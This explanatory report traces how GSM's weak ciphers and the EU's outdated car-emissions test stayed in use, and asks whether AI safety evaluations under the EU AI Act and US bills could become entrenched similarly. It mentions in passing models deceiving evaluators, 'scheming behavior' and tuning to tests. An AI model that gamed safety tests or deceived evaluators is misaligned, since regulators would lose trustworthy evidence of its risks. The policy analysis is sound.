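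The choice between WCDMA and CDMA2000 mattered most to operators that already used CDMA. According to Cabral and Salant, these operators could move to CDMA2000 by replacing some radio equipment at their base stations and updating the software in their exchanges, but they could not easily move to WCDMA. A GSM operator faced about the same cost either way. The Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo urged the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to approve only WCDMA, which would have reduced the value of its rival KDDI's CDMA network.

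The European Union and Japan also asked the ITU for a single standard based on WCDMA. Qualcomm refused to license its patents for it, which made a global standard almost impossible under ITU rules. The American government took Qualcomm's side. In the compromise, the ITU approved WCDMA, CDMA2000 and a Chinese design called TD-SCDMA. The large suppliers recognised Qualcomm's patents, and Qualcomm let them build WCDMA. Phone makers then paid Qualcomm about 5% of the price of each phone.

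European law left a little room for other systems. Each member state had to ensure that at least one operator used WCDMA, which encouraged the others to choose it too so that their customers could roam across Europe. Cabral and Salant add that the EU dropped a stricter requirement under American pressure, but that national regulators divided the 3G bands in a way that made CDMA2000 difficult to deploy. No operator deployed it in those bands, though Norwegian, Swedish and Danish operators later used it at 450 MHz.

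In 1998 the EU planned for extensive 3G service by 2002, but *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (Hillebrand, 2007) dates only the first networks to that year. 3G passed 100 million users in 2006, the year GSM passed two billion. The patent dispute was only one reason for the delay. European operators also had to buy separate licences for 3G in a new band, and they spent more than $100 billion on them at auction. Telecom shares then crashed in 2001, leaving many operators with heavy debts.

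### The move to 4G

In June 2001 the trade magazine eWeek declared that GSM had won the standards war. eWeek's *Winner Take All* (2001) predicted that Verizon, which had 27 million of the 34 million CDMA customers in the United States and Canada, would switch to GSM's successor for 3G. Verizon instead stayed with CDMA2000 for 3G and switched for 4G, when the GSM side had also abandoned code division.

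4G uses a third method, orthogonal frequency-division multiple access (OFDMA). The base station divides a wide channel into many narrow subcarriers, spaced so that they do not interfere, and shares them out among the phones. In LTE, the main 4G standard, the subcarriers are 15 kHz apart and the base station can reassign them every millisecond. A phone can therefore have most of the channel while a web page loads and none of it while the user reads, which suits internet traffic because it comes in bursts. Phones in the same cell hardly interfere with each other, as in GSM, but neighbouring cells can use the same frequencies, as in CDMA.

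*Wireless Infrastructure* (2008) predicted three rival 4G systems, LTE from Ericsson, Ultra Mobile Broadband from Qualcomm and WiMAX from Intel, and called agreement on a single technology unlikely. But Verizon had already chosen LTE in 2007, Qualcomm abandoned its own system in November 2008, and other CDMA operators, including KDDI, also moved to LTE. The switch to OFDMA probably made this easier. It required every operator to buy new radio equipment, so CDMA operators no longer had a cheap upgrade as a reason to stay outside the larger market.

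### What carried over

GSM's core network lasted longer than its radio link. WCDMA base stations connected to an updated version of the GSM core, so operators could keep their subscriber databases and much of their switching equipment. Operators changed the core in stages. Around 2000 they added packet-data equipment alongside the telephone exchanges, and a 2001 revision of the standard separated the part of an exchange that controls a call from the part that carries it.

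4G finally replaced the core with one that carries only data packets, but kept the old division of work between a subscriber's home operator and foreign networks. The new core had no telephone exchanges, so early 4G phones had to drop back to 2G or 3G to make a call. Some phones still depend on this for emergency calls.

The SIM card also survived in a changed form. Engineers stopped developing its original 2G specification in 2001, and the successor has stronger security. American CDMA operators, which had programmed the subscription into the phone itself, adopted SIM cards when they moved to LTE.

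The organisation behind GSM lasted too, under a different name. In 1998 ETSI and standards bodies from other regions founded the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) to write the WCDMA specifications. ETSI handed its remaining GSM work to 3GPP in 2000 and closed its own group. 3GPP's members now include bodies from the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea. The CDMA operators that chose LTE therefore adopted a standard from GSM's successor organisation.

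The new radio technology did little to change who dominated the industry. Four former monopolies (British Telecom, Deutsche Telekom, France Télécom and Telefónica) and two newer groups (Vodafone and Hutchison) won the largest share of the important European 3G licences. In 2004 Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel held 81% of the market for GSM-family network equipment. Including the Japanese partners of two of them, they held 84% of the WCDMA equipment market.

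### How releases changed the standard from within

GSM's engineers planned early on to publish the standard in stages. Phase 2 followed in 1995 and added fax and data services, as well as changes that made later expansion easier. After that, ETSI and then 3GPP issued numbered releases every year or every few years. The 1997 and 1998 releases added packet data and adaptive speech coding. Packet data reached about 50,000 bits per second on GSM's existing radio channels, and the speech coding raised GSM's capacity. Release 99 introduced WCDMA, and Release 8 introduced LTE in 2008.

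Engineers freeze each release, as they did the first phase, so that manufacturers can build to a stable specification while work continues on the next release. Anyone who wants a change submits a numbered request, and if the responsible meeting approves it, the specification gets a new version number. Networks built to a new release still serve older phones, so operators could add packet data without asking customers to replace their phones.

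This system made GSM much less rigid than a single fixed text would have been, but it also allowed old functions to accumulate. Phones built to earlier releases stay in use for years, and operators cannot easily remove the functions those phones need while networks still have to serve them.

### How long the law lagged

The 1987 directive still reserved spectrum at 900 MHz for GSM when the first European 3G networks opened. Governments had given 3G a separate band near 2 GHz, so it could launch anyway, but it could not use the 900 MHz band. Signals travel farther at 900 MHz, so an operator needs fewer base stations to cover the countryside.

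The European Union's *Directive 2009/114/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) ended the exclusive reservation of the 900 MHz band for GSM, 22 years after the original law and 11 years after Europe had settled the basic design of WCDMA. CEPT, the European body where GSM began, had first produced technical reports showing that GSM and WCDMA could share the band. The amended *Council Directive of 25 June 1987 on the frequency bands* (1987) requires governments to open the band to GSM, WCDMA and other systems that can coexist with GSM. Governments had until 9 May 2010 to put this into national law.

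By then, operators with 900 MHz licences had an advantage because they could use this spectrum for 3G at lower cost than rivals without it. Lawmakers therefore told governments to check whether the change would distort competition and, where justified, to redistribute the spectrum.

The amended directive made later changes easier by letting the Commission admit new systems through technical measures rather than a new directive, as it did with LTE in 2011.

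### Weak ciphers

Encryption failed more seriously than any other part of GSM. Calls still connect after a weak cipher has stopped protecting them, so customers notice nothing and still feel secure. Similarly, people still feel reassured by a weak safety test after it has stopped protecting them.

To check a subscriber's identity, a GSM network sends the phone a random number, which the SIM card uses with its secret key to calculate a reply. The SIM also calculates a temporary key for encrypting the radio link. 3GPP's *Security related network functions* (2024), the current specification for GSM security, provides for checking the subscriber's identity, hiding it from eavesdroppers and encrypting the link. It contains no general way for the phone to check the network, so a phone can connect to a false base station. 3G added such a check, but a phone that still accepts 2G connections remains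 vulnerable to false 2G base stations.

Each operator can choose its own method for identifying subscribers, since only its own SIM cards and databases use it. The ciphers for the radio link, known as A5, must be the same everywhere for roaming to work.

GSM's designers developed A5/1 and A5/2 in secret in the late 1980s. *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010) reports that they deliberately made A5/2 weaker, for sale to the Eastern bloc, while Western Europe would use A5/1. 3GPP's *LS on removal of A5/2 from handsets* (2004) shows that Phase 1 phones had to support only A5/1 and unencrypted calls, but Phase 2 phones also had to support A5/2. New phones everywhere therefore had to include a cipher that had been weakened to meet export rules.

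| Algorithm | Evidence of weakness | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| A5/2, for calls | Researchers expected real-time breaks in 1999 and published a serious attack in 2003 | 3GPP banned it from phones in 2007 |
| COMP128-1, for identifying subscribers | Broken in about 1997 | The industry was still discussing withdrawal in November 2009 |
| A5/1, for calls | Broken by 2010 | Still compulsory in phones in the 2024 specification |
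| GEA-1, for data | Researchers published a full analysis in 2021 | Barred from phones since 2013, but still present in some in 2021 |

The 2003 attack on A5/2 also put calls encrypted with A5/1 at risk, because phones used the same temporary key with both ciphers. Adding a better cipher would not have solved this, so the industry had to remove A5/2 from phones.

*A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (GSMA, May 2004) proposed to complete the withdrawal by the end of 2005, but it took until July 2007. GSMA wrote that most of the world's GSM operators used A5/2 because of export controls, though 3GPP's reply that month changed "most" to "some". GSMA had already obtained permission to export A5/1 to these operators and assumed that switching would take a minor software upgrade.

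Osmocom's *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, a history by a free-software project, uses minutes of the industry's meetings to explain the delay. In July 2006 some manufacturers did not want to remove A5/2 from their phones because some operators still used it. Most of the operators that needed persuading were in North America. GSMA argued that A5/2 protected customers no better than no encryption, so operators had no reason to insist on it. Others worried that phones without A5/2 would warn customers about unencrypted calls, but GSMA pointed out that operators could turn off the warning with a SIM card setting.

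The industry was even slower to introduce a replacement for A5/1. 3GPP published a stronger cipher, A5/3, in May 2002 and wanted phones and networks to support it by October 2004. In May 2007 GSMA's security group was "gravely concerned" that almost none did. Engineers tested A5/3 on a live network in Switzerland in November 2009, with ten phones from seven manufacturers. By then others were close to breaking A5/1. A5/3 still used the same temporary key as A5/1, so it had the problem that forced the removal of A5/2.

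Osmocom and *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* both accuse the industry of having no interest in security. The minutes support a narrower criticism, because they show that the security specialists understood the danger and pressed for change but could not make operators and manufacturers act.

The GSM specification requires that operators be able to introduce new ciphers during the system's lifetime, and it has room for seven versions of A5. But it also requires networks to refuse service to any phone that lacks A5/1, so a manufacturer that dropped this broken cipher on its own would sell phones that did not work.

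The data cipher GEA-1 was in use for over 20 years before researchers from Germany, France and Norway published its design, which they had obtained from an anonymous source. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, concluded that somebody had deliberately limited GEA-1's strength to 40 bits, although its 64-bit key should have given an attacker about 17 million times as many possibilities to search. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), the odds of such a weakness arising by chance are about the same as those of winning the German lottery twice in a row. The probable motive was to comply with export rules, since France allowed companies to export 40-bit encryption in the 1990s (Leurent, 2022, *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*).

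By 2021 the practical danger was small, because most data travelled over 4G and was further encrypted. But the team found GEA-1 in current Android phones and iPhones, eight years after the standard banned it. Its successor, GEA-2, was also weak, though apparently by accident. In December 2023, 3GPP banned both in the Release 8 specification, probably because the earlier ban on GEA-1 covered only newer releases.

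### 2G in 2026

Several European countries have closed 3G, the newer system, and kept GSM.

| Country | 3G | 2G |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Closed in 2021 | Deutsche Telekom to close in June 2028 and Vodafone in September 2028, with Vodafone serving critical devices until 2030 |
| Belgium | Closed | All three operators to close in 2028 and 2029 |
| United Kingdom | Due to close by early 2026 | O2 to begin closing in 2029, all operators by 2033 |
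| France | Due to close in 2028 and 2029 | Orange closed in October 2026, with SFR and Bouygues Telecom due to follow by mid-December |

The German dates come from Euro Security's *NG eCall*, the Belgian ones from The Brussels Times' *Belgian operators to phase out 2G mobile networks affecting smart meters* (2026), and the British limit of 2033 from the regulator Ofcom's *3G and 2G switch-off*. For France, Lausson's *Orange éteint définitivement sa 2G* (2026) covers 2G, and Boero's *Des téléphones 4G pourraient ne plus joindre les secours* (2026) covers 3G.

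TelecomLead's *Europe Leads Global 2G and 3G Network Switch-off*, which summarises research by the analyst firm Omdia, attributes the survival of 2G mainly to connected machines. Most people replace a phone after a few years, but lifts, alarms, electricity meters and cars stay in service much longer, and many contain a GSM radio. Keeping a network running for them is expensive. Hale (2026) reports in *O2 to begin UK 2G switchoff in 2029* that O2's British 2G network carries 0.5% of the company's traffic but uses 10% of the power at its sites.

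Cars are the hardest case. Since 2018 European law has required new car models to include eCall, a system that calls the emergency services after a crash. It uses 2G or 3G, although 4G was already widespread when the requirement took effect. A study for the European Commission estimates that 64 million vehicles could lose eCall as the networks close. The European Commission's *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down* (2026) says the study advises every country to keep at least one of the older networks until 2030 or later, because owners are unlikely to be able to buy replacement units before then. A version of eCall for newer networks became compulsory only in January 2026, and at first only for new models.

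Some newer phones also depend on the old networks. Belgium's regulator warned in November 2026 that certain 4G and 5G phones will not be able to reach emergency services once 2G closes (The Brussels Times, *Certain 4G and 5G devices could lose access to emergency services*, 2026). The European Emergency Number Association (EENA, 2026) wants operators to postpone the closures until they have solved such problems.

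### What made a part replaceable

Operators could replace GSM's radio link because the old and new links worked side by side. Manufacturers put both radios into one phone, governments gave 3G its own spectrum, and operators extended the new networks town by town, so customers never had to switch all at once. Operators also invested because they expected to sell data services.

Changing the core network needed less coordination, because an operator could rebuild its own exchanges as long as they still sent standard messages to phones and other networks. Each operator could also have replaced COMP128-1 on its own by issuing new SIM cards, but many still had not done so 12 years after researchers broke it. New cards cost money, and customers would not have noticed the improvement.

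Running old and new versions together also weakens security. A strong cipher helps much less if the phone still accepts a weak one that uses the same key, whereas a second radio link does not make the first one worse. The industry therefore had to remove the weak cipher everywhere, including from the phones of customers whose operators had never used it.

A5/2 finally disappeared from new phones after GSMA persuaded operators to stop using it and 3GPP banned it. The certification bodies also changed their tests to check that phones did not contain it. GEA-1 was banned in 2013, but manufacturers went on including it, which suggests that nobody was checking their phones for it.

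## How AI safety evaluations are becoming standards

European Union law now requires companies that build the most advanced AI models to evaluate them. California and New York require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These rules are process standards, and they leave the choice of test to the company.

Measurement methods have no such legal backing yet. The broadest guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) from NAAIMES, a network of government evaluators, explains how to run and score a test. It is voluntary and does not specify which test to use. Many tests exist, such as AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, but neither EU nor American law requires developers to run any particular one.

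### The duty to evaluate in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, separately from AI systems that do a specific job. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of such models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

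The requirements that a protocol be standardised and that it reflect the state of the art can conflict, because a protocol becomes standard when people agree on it and stop changing it, while the state of the art keeps advancing. Still, the state-of-the-art requirement is a safeguard that GSM lacked. A company that kept using an agreed but outdated protocol could be breaking the law, whereas the 1987 directive reserved radio bands for a common specification without requiring anyone to keep it up to date.

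myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* lists three ways companies can show that they comply. They can follow a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, follow the harmonised standard once it does, or propose other means for the European Commission to assess. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal.

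Only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so the authorities have to show that a product which follows the standard breaks the law. Following the code gives a company no such protection, so if a test in the code turned out to be weak, the Commission could ask for better evidence without first rebutting a presumption of conformity.

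### What the Code of Practice fixes

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models, and thought it might shape expectations worldwide. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. In an accompanying statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

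A company that signs the code writes its own safety framework, so it proposes both the tests and the pass mark. It defines levels of risk, states which risks it will accept and justifies both. It runs light tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training, and makes a full assessment before release.

The code is more demanding about the quality of those tests. According to NAAIMES, it requires them to show three things:

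- internal validity, meaning that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test
- external validity, meaning that the result also holds outside the test
- reproducibility, meaning that other testers can get the same result

The maze puzzle from the student security competition would probably fail on external validity as evidence of hacking skill.

Testers must also try hard to bring out what a model can do, which specialists call elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement as using methods that are state of the art, guard against deception by the model and match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. Testers might give the model more computing time, extra tools or additional training. This measurement requirement sets a goal but leaves the technique open.

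Outside evaluators must also assess the model, with two exceptions described in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company can skip the outside assessment if its model is comparably safe to one that has already been assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The company must give any outside evaluators adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

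The code is partly protected against becoming outdated. Companies must keep their frameworks state of the art and record each change. The drafters also wrote that if a company can show equal or better safety with a more efficient method, others should consider adopting it. But they left updating the code itself to the Commission, and asked it to review the code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

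The computing threshold that determines who has to test is the most rigid number in these rules. The drafters warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, might cover hundreds within a few years. They asked the Commission to update it and to consider measures other than computing power.

### The late European standards

Europe's harmonised standards for AI are years behind schedule. The Commission requested the first ones in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together on AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and cover ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

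In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked their AI committee to form a small group of experts, all already active in the work, to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

By October 2026 one harmonised standard was in place, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. It is a process standard, covering how a company organises its work. The rules it supports will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, because lawmakers postponed them, partly for lack of standards.

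Hurrying the work by using a small drafting group excludes most of the interested parties. Experts can normally take part through their national standards bodies, which is more open than the early GSM meetings were. But in November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency in how the AI standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

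Work on standards for general-purpose models has not begun. The Act provides for them (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to try out the Code of Practice first, and that companies might therefore have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

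This delay resembles the policy in Choi's model, in which a government tries several technologies before settling on one. Under the code, companies can use different tests for the same danger. The Commission can learn which tests work best only if somebody compares the results, and it has few people to do that.

### What the Commission can enforce

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The code's drafters had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit.

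The Commission has used the mildest of these powers, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how the companies changed their risk assessments afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results. Phones continued to contain the GSM data cipher GEA-1 for years after the standard banned it, which supports their case for verification.

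If the Commission begins testing models regularly, it will have to choose its own tests, and developers will probably want to pass them before release. A test could then become compulsory in practice even if no standards body has approved it.

### Agreement among government evaluators

The NAAIMES guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded the network in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and later gave it its current name. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

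The points of agreement are mostly rules of good science. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods so others can repeat the work, check transcripts for errors and state how uncertain the results are. They should also test in several languages, because a safeguard that works in one may fail in another.

The open questions show how far the members are from a common test:

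- Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm?
- Which measurements should come first when money and time are short?
- Which details should evaluators keep secret because they could help someone cause harm?
- How flexible should a template for reports be?
- How should evaluators test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone?

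AI evaluators have yet to agree on whether a test needs to start from a particular threat, whereas the delegations at Madeira in 1987 already shared six criteria for judging the GSM candidates.

In July 2026 the network followed up with its first full guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that some members had published their own answers to the open questions. France's institute recommends starting with cheap tests and testing further only where those find something. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to understand and trust the results, but withhold sensitive material such as test questions about biological weapons.

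The guidance covers only automated tests, in which a computer program, often another AI model, grades the answers. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), such as AISI's simulated network attack. The network plans to address agents next.

NAAIMES says evaluators should score every model in the same way but may need to prompt models differently, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little of what another can do. Using the same prompt for every model would make the scores look more comparable but make some of them less accurate. The network also warns that automation favours abilities a machine can easily score. The first common methods may therefore suit the easiest tests better than the most important ones.

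The guidance builds mainly on an American draft, AI 800-2, from the standards agency NIST. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, hosted the meeting in San Diego where the members worked out their points of agreement. NIST (2026) noted that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including the draft, and that the centre would continue to promote American interests in the network.

### Industry and international standards

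Industry has its own voluntary projects. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard and grades the answers on a five-step scale, so it specifies both what is tested and how it is scored. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for leading AI developers, publishes guidance on how its members assess dangerous capabilities.

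The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also have a project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Such a text could gain a role in European law because CEN's agreement with ISO lets it adopt international standards in full. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models and accepted the ISO text, following it would bring a presumption of conformity.

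The European Commission found that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international management standard for AI, did not match the AI Act. Instead of adopting it, the Commission asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

### State laws and the bills in Congress

American states have focused on making AI companies disclose what they do. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some harms. In 2025 the bill's author introduced SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as a set of transparency rules and whistleblower protections. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since become law. Both define catastrophic risk as the risk of death, serious injury or property damage from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an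 emerging consensus around having companies write and publish safety frameworks.

Illinois lawmakers went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which adds third-party audits. An auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, but that check does not settle which tests the company should have promised. In *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Hashim listed safety standards and mandatory outside evaluations of models among the steps states might take next.

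The federal government has no comparable law, but a White House task force, the SI Force, has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills that would go further.

| Proposal | Who would test | What it would fix |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government, with tests before internal as well as public use |
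| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three would leave the tests to a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which would set up a system of evaluations. All three would also let the government block dangerous models.

The licence in the MONITOR Act is the closest equivalent to Europe's reserved radio bands. The government would control permission to release a model, which every developer would need, and developers would have to produce whatever test results the regulator demanded. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

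The SAFE AI Act could lead to a common measurement method by another route. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, CAISI would need an agreed measure of capability and would have to keep using it long enough to calculate a rate of growth. The bill has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

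An earlier proposal came closer to setting the content of tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have required the Energy Department to launch standardised evaluations, some of them classified, for dangers including loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior". The department would have had 90 days to do so, whereas GSM's engineers took almost five years to go from their first mandate to choosing a radio method.

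The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used the same threshold (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026). This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model could be subject to the EU's duty to evaluate but not the American one.

### How close this is to GSM in 1987

China is closer than the EU or the United States to requiring a test, although its rules concern the content chatbots produce more than dangerous capabilities. Under a 2024 technical standard from its cybersecurity standards committee, providers of public chatbots must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Each provider writes its own questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Regulators use the standard when they decide whether a service may open to the public.

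By the end of 1987, GSM had a tested radio method, committed operators and reserved spectrum. AI safety evaluation has nothing similar in the EU or the United States, where no common test has been selected in competition with others and developers have not promised to use one.

The European rules are closer to GSM's position in 1982, when CEPT had only just set up its working group, but the legal preparations are further along. GSM's designers chose the technology before the Council protected it, whereas the AI Act already provides a presumption of conformity for anyone who follows a standard that nobody has started to write. Once the Commission accepts such a standard, it will have legal weight from the day it is listed, without the years of separate agreements and contracts that GSM needed.

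For now, early commitment to measurement methods is more likely than early commitment to particular tests. Ten governments already share guidance based largely on one American draft, and regulators that need a method could quickly adopt that guidance. This would not require anyone to use a weak test, but it could settle how evaluators run and score tests before they agree on what to measure.

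## How a weak safety test could become hard to replace

A weak AI safety test could stay in use long after its flaws are known, even though a test should be easier to replace than a mobile network, which requires new masts and phones. In a close precedent, the European Union kept approving cars with an unrealistic laboratory test for more than ten years after officials knew about the problem.

### Europe's car-emissions test

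The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) was a laboratory test in which a car followed a fixed driving pattern on rollers. The car started with a cold engine in a room at 20 to 30 °C, repeated a slow urban pattern four times and then drove once at higher speeds. The test took about 20 minutes, with the air conditioning off. The urban pattern dated from 1970, and regulators last updated the cycle in 1997. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, points out in *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) that the cycle's designers did not intend it to measure average fuel consumption or carbon dioxide emissions. The EU nevertheless based binding carbon dioxide limits on it in 2009.

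*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a later report in the same series, compared the official figures with fuel records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. New cars emitted 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Over the same years the official average fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while estimated emissions on the road fell by only 10%. Some of the records came from drivers who chose to submit them, but a representative German survey gave similar results.

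Most of the growth in the gap came from carmakers preparing cars for the test and using loopholes in its rules. For example, they supplied their own figures for the air and rolling resistance that the rollers simulate, and independent testers measured higher values. The gap also jumped when carmakers redesigned a model, which suggests they were designing for the test. A company that reported realistic figures had to spend more than its rivals to meet the same limit.

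The test failed more seriously for nitrogen oxides, which damage health. The EU tightened its limits for diesel cars several times, but emissions on the road hardly changed in 15 years and averaged two to four times the limit. The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that the European Commission and national authorities had known about the gap since at least 2004–2005. It also found that carmakers could have met the limits on the road with available technology, but some had chosen cheaper equipment that worked only in the laboratory.

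Researchers had already built a more realistic driving cycle, called Artemis, from records of how people drive, but engineers would have had to adapt it for approving cars. In 2007 lawmakers wanted to reduce soot quickly, so they did not wait for a better test. They told the Commission to keep the existing test under review and change it if it no longer reflected real driving.

### Who resisted, and what changed

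The EU eventually replaced the NEDC laboratory test with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) and added a separate road test that measured nitrogen oxides with portable instruments. Both tests applied to new models from September 2017.

The evidence of resistance is strongest for the road test. The Commission's research centre had concluded in November 2010 that portable instruments were reliable enough. Six governments, including France, Italy and Spain, blocked the first vote on the road test in March 2015, but this added only two months of delay. Much of the delay came earlier, in a working group where industry experts held more than half the seats and, according to the European Parliament, kept reopening settled questions. The road test at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the legal limit.

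Some of the delay had more innocent causes. Early portable instruments were inaccurate, and several Commission witnesses told the inquiry that reaching agreement in the EU takes time. The inquiry accepted that both factors contributed but concluded that they could not explain the whole delay.

Carmakers also tried to postpone the WLTP. *European carmakers seek delay to tougher emissions testing* (Fioretti and Lewis, 2015) reported on a paper in which the industry's European association said it could not envisage testing before January 2020. According to the environmental group Bellona, the attempt failed because enough governments supported the Commission's date of September 2017. By April 2017 an industry leaflet (wltpfacts.eu, 2017) described the NEDC as outdated and welcomed its successor.

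The growing gap led the Commission to replace the NEDC, according to Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*. Outsiders had made the gap hard to ignore by publishing new measurements every year. The Volkswagen scandal of September 2015, over illegal software that let cars pass the test, then sped up work on the road test. The scandal cannot have started the move to the WLTP, because carmakers were already trying to delay that test in May.

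The WLTP narrowed the gap between official and on-road emissions, but the gap then began to grow again. newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024) reported a gap of 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one in 2018. By 2022 official emissions had fallen by another 7.3%, but on-road emissions by only 2.3%. New cars now carry fuel meters, which showed a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel cars registered in 2021 (Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*). These figures are not directly comparable with the 8%, because they come from a different source. Plug-in hybrids emit about five times their official value, according to ICCT's *On the Way to ‘Real-World’ CO2 Values?* (2026).

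### Six ways a test could become entrenched

GSM and the car test suggest six mechanisms that could keep a weak AI safety test in use. All six are still partly conjecture for AI, because no particular test is compulsory yet in the EU or the United States.

| Mechanism | GSM counterpart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of results | Roaming | Weakened the car test, but little evidence that it prevented a better one |
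| Presumption of conformity | Reserved spectrum | Good evidence from cars for a similar effect |
| Trained auditors and test equipment | Installed base | Mostly conjecture |
| Comparability of scores over time | Support for older phones | Good evidence from cars |
| Tuning to the test | No close counterpart | Strong evidence from cars, early signs in AI |
| Weaker incentives to build better tests | Shared gains from improving GSM | Conjecture based on an economic model |

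**Mutual recognition** means that one jurisdiction accepts test results from another. It would save developers from repeating tests in every country, and each new partner would make the shared test more valuable, just as each new country that adopted GSM made roaming more valuable. In the EU, a car approved by one national authority could be sold in every member state. The European Parliament's *Draft conclusions of the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* warned that carmakers could therefore choose the authority with the most lenient interpretation and the lowest fees. If one country refused a car, no effective system stopped the company from applying in another.

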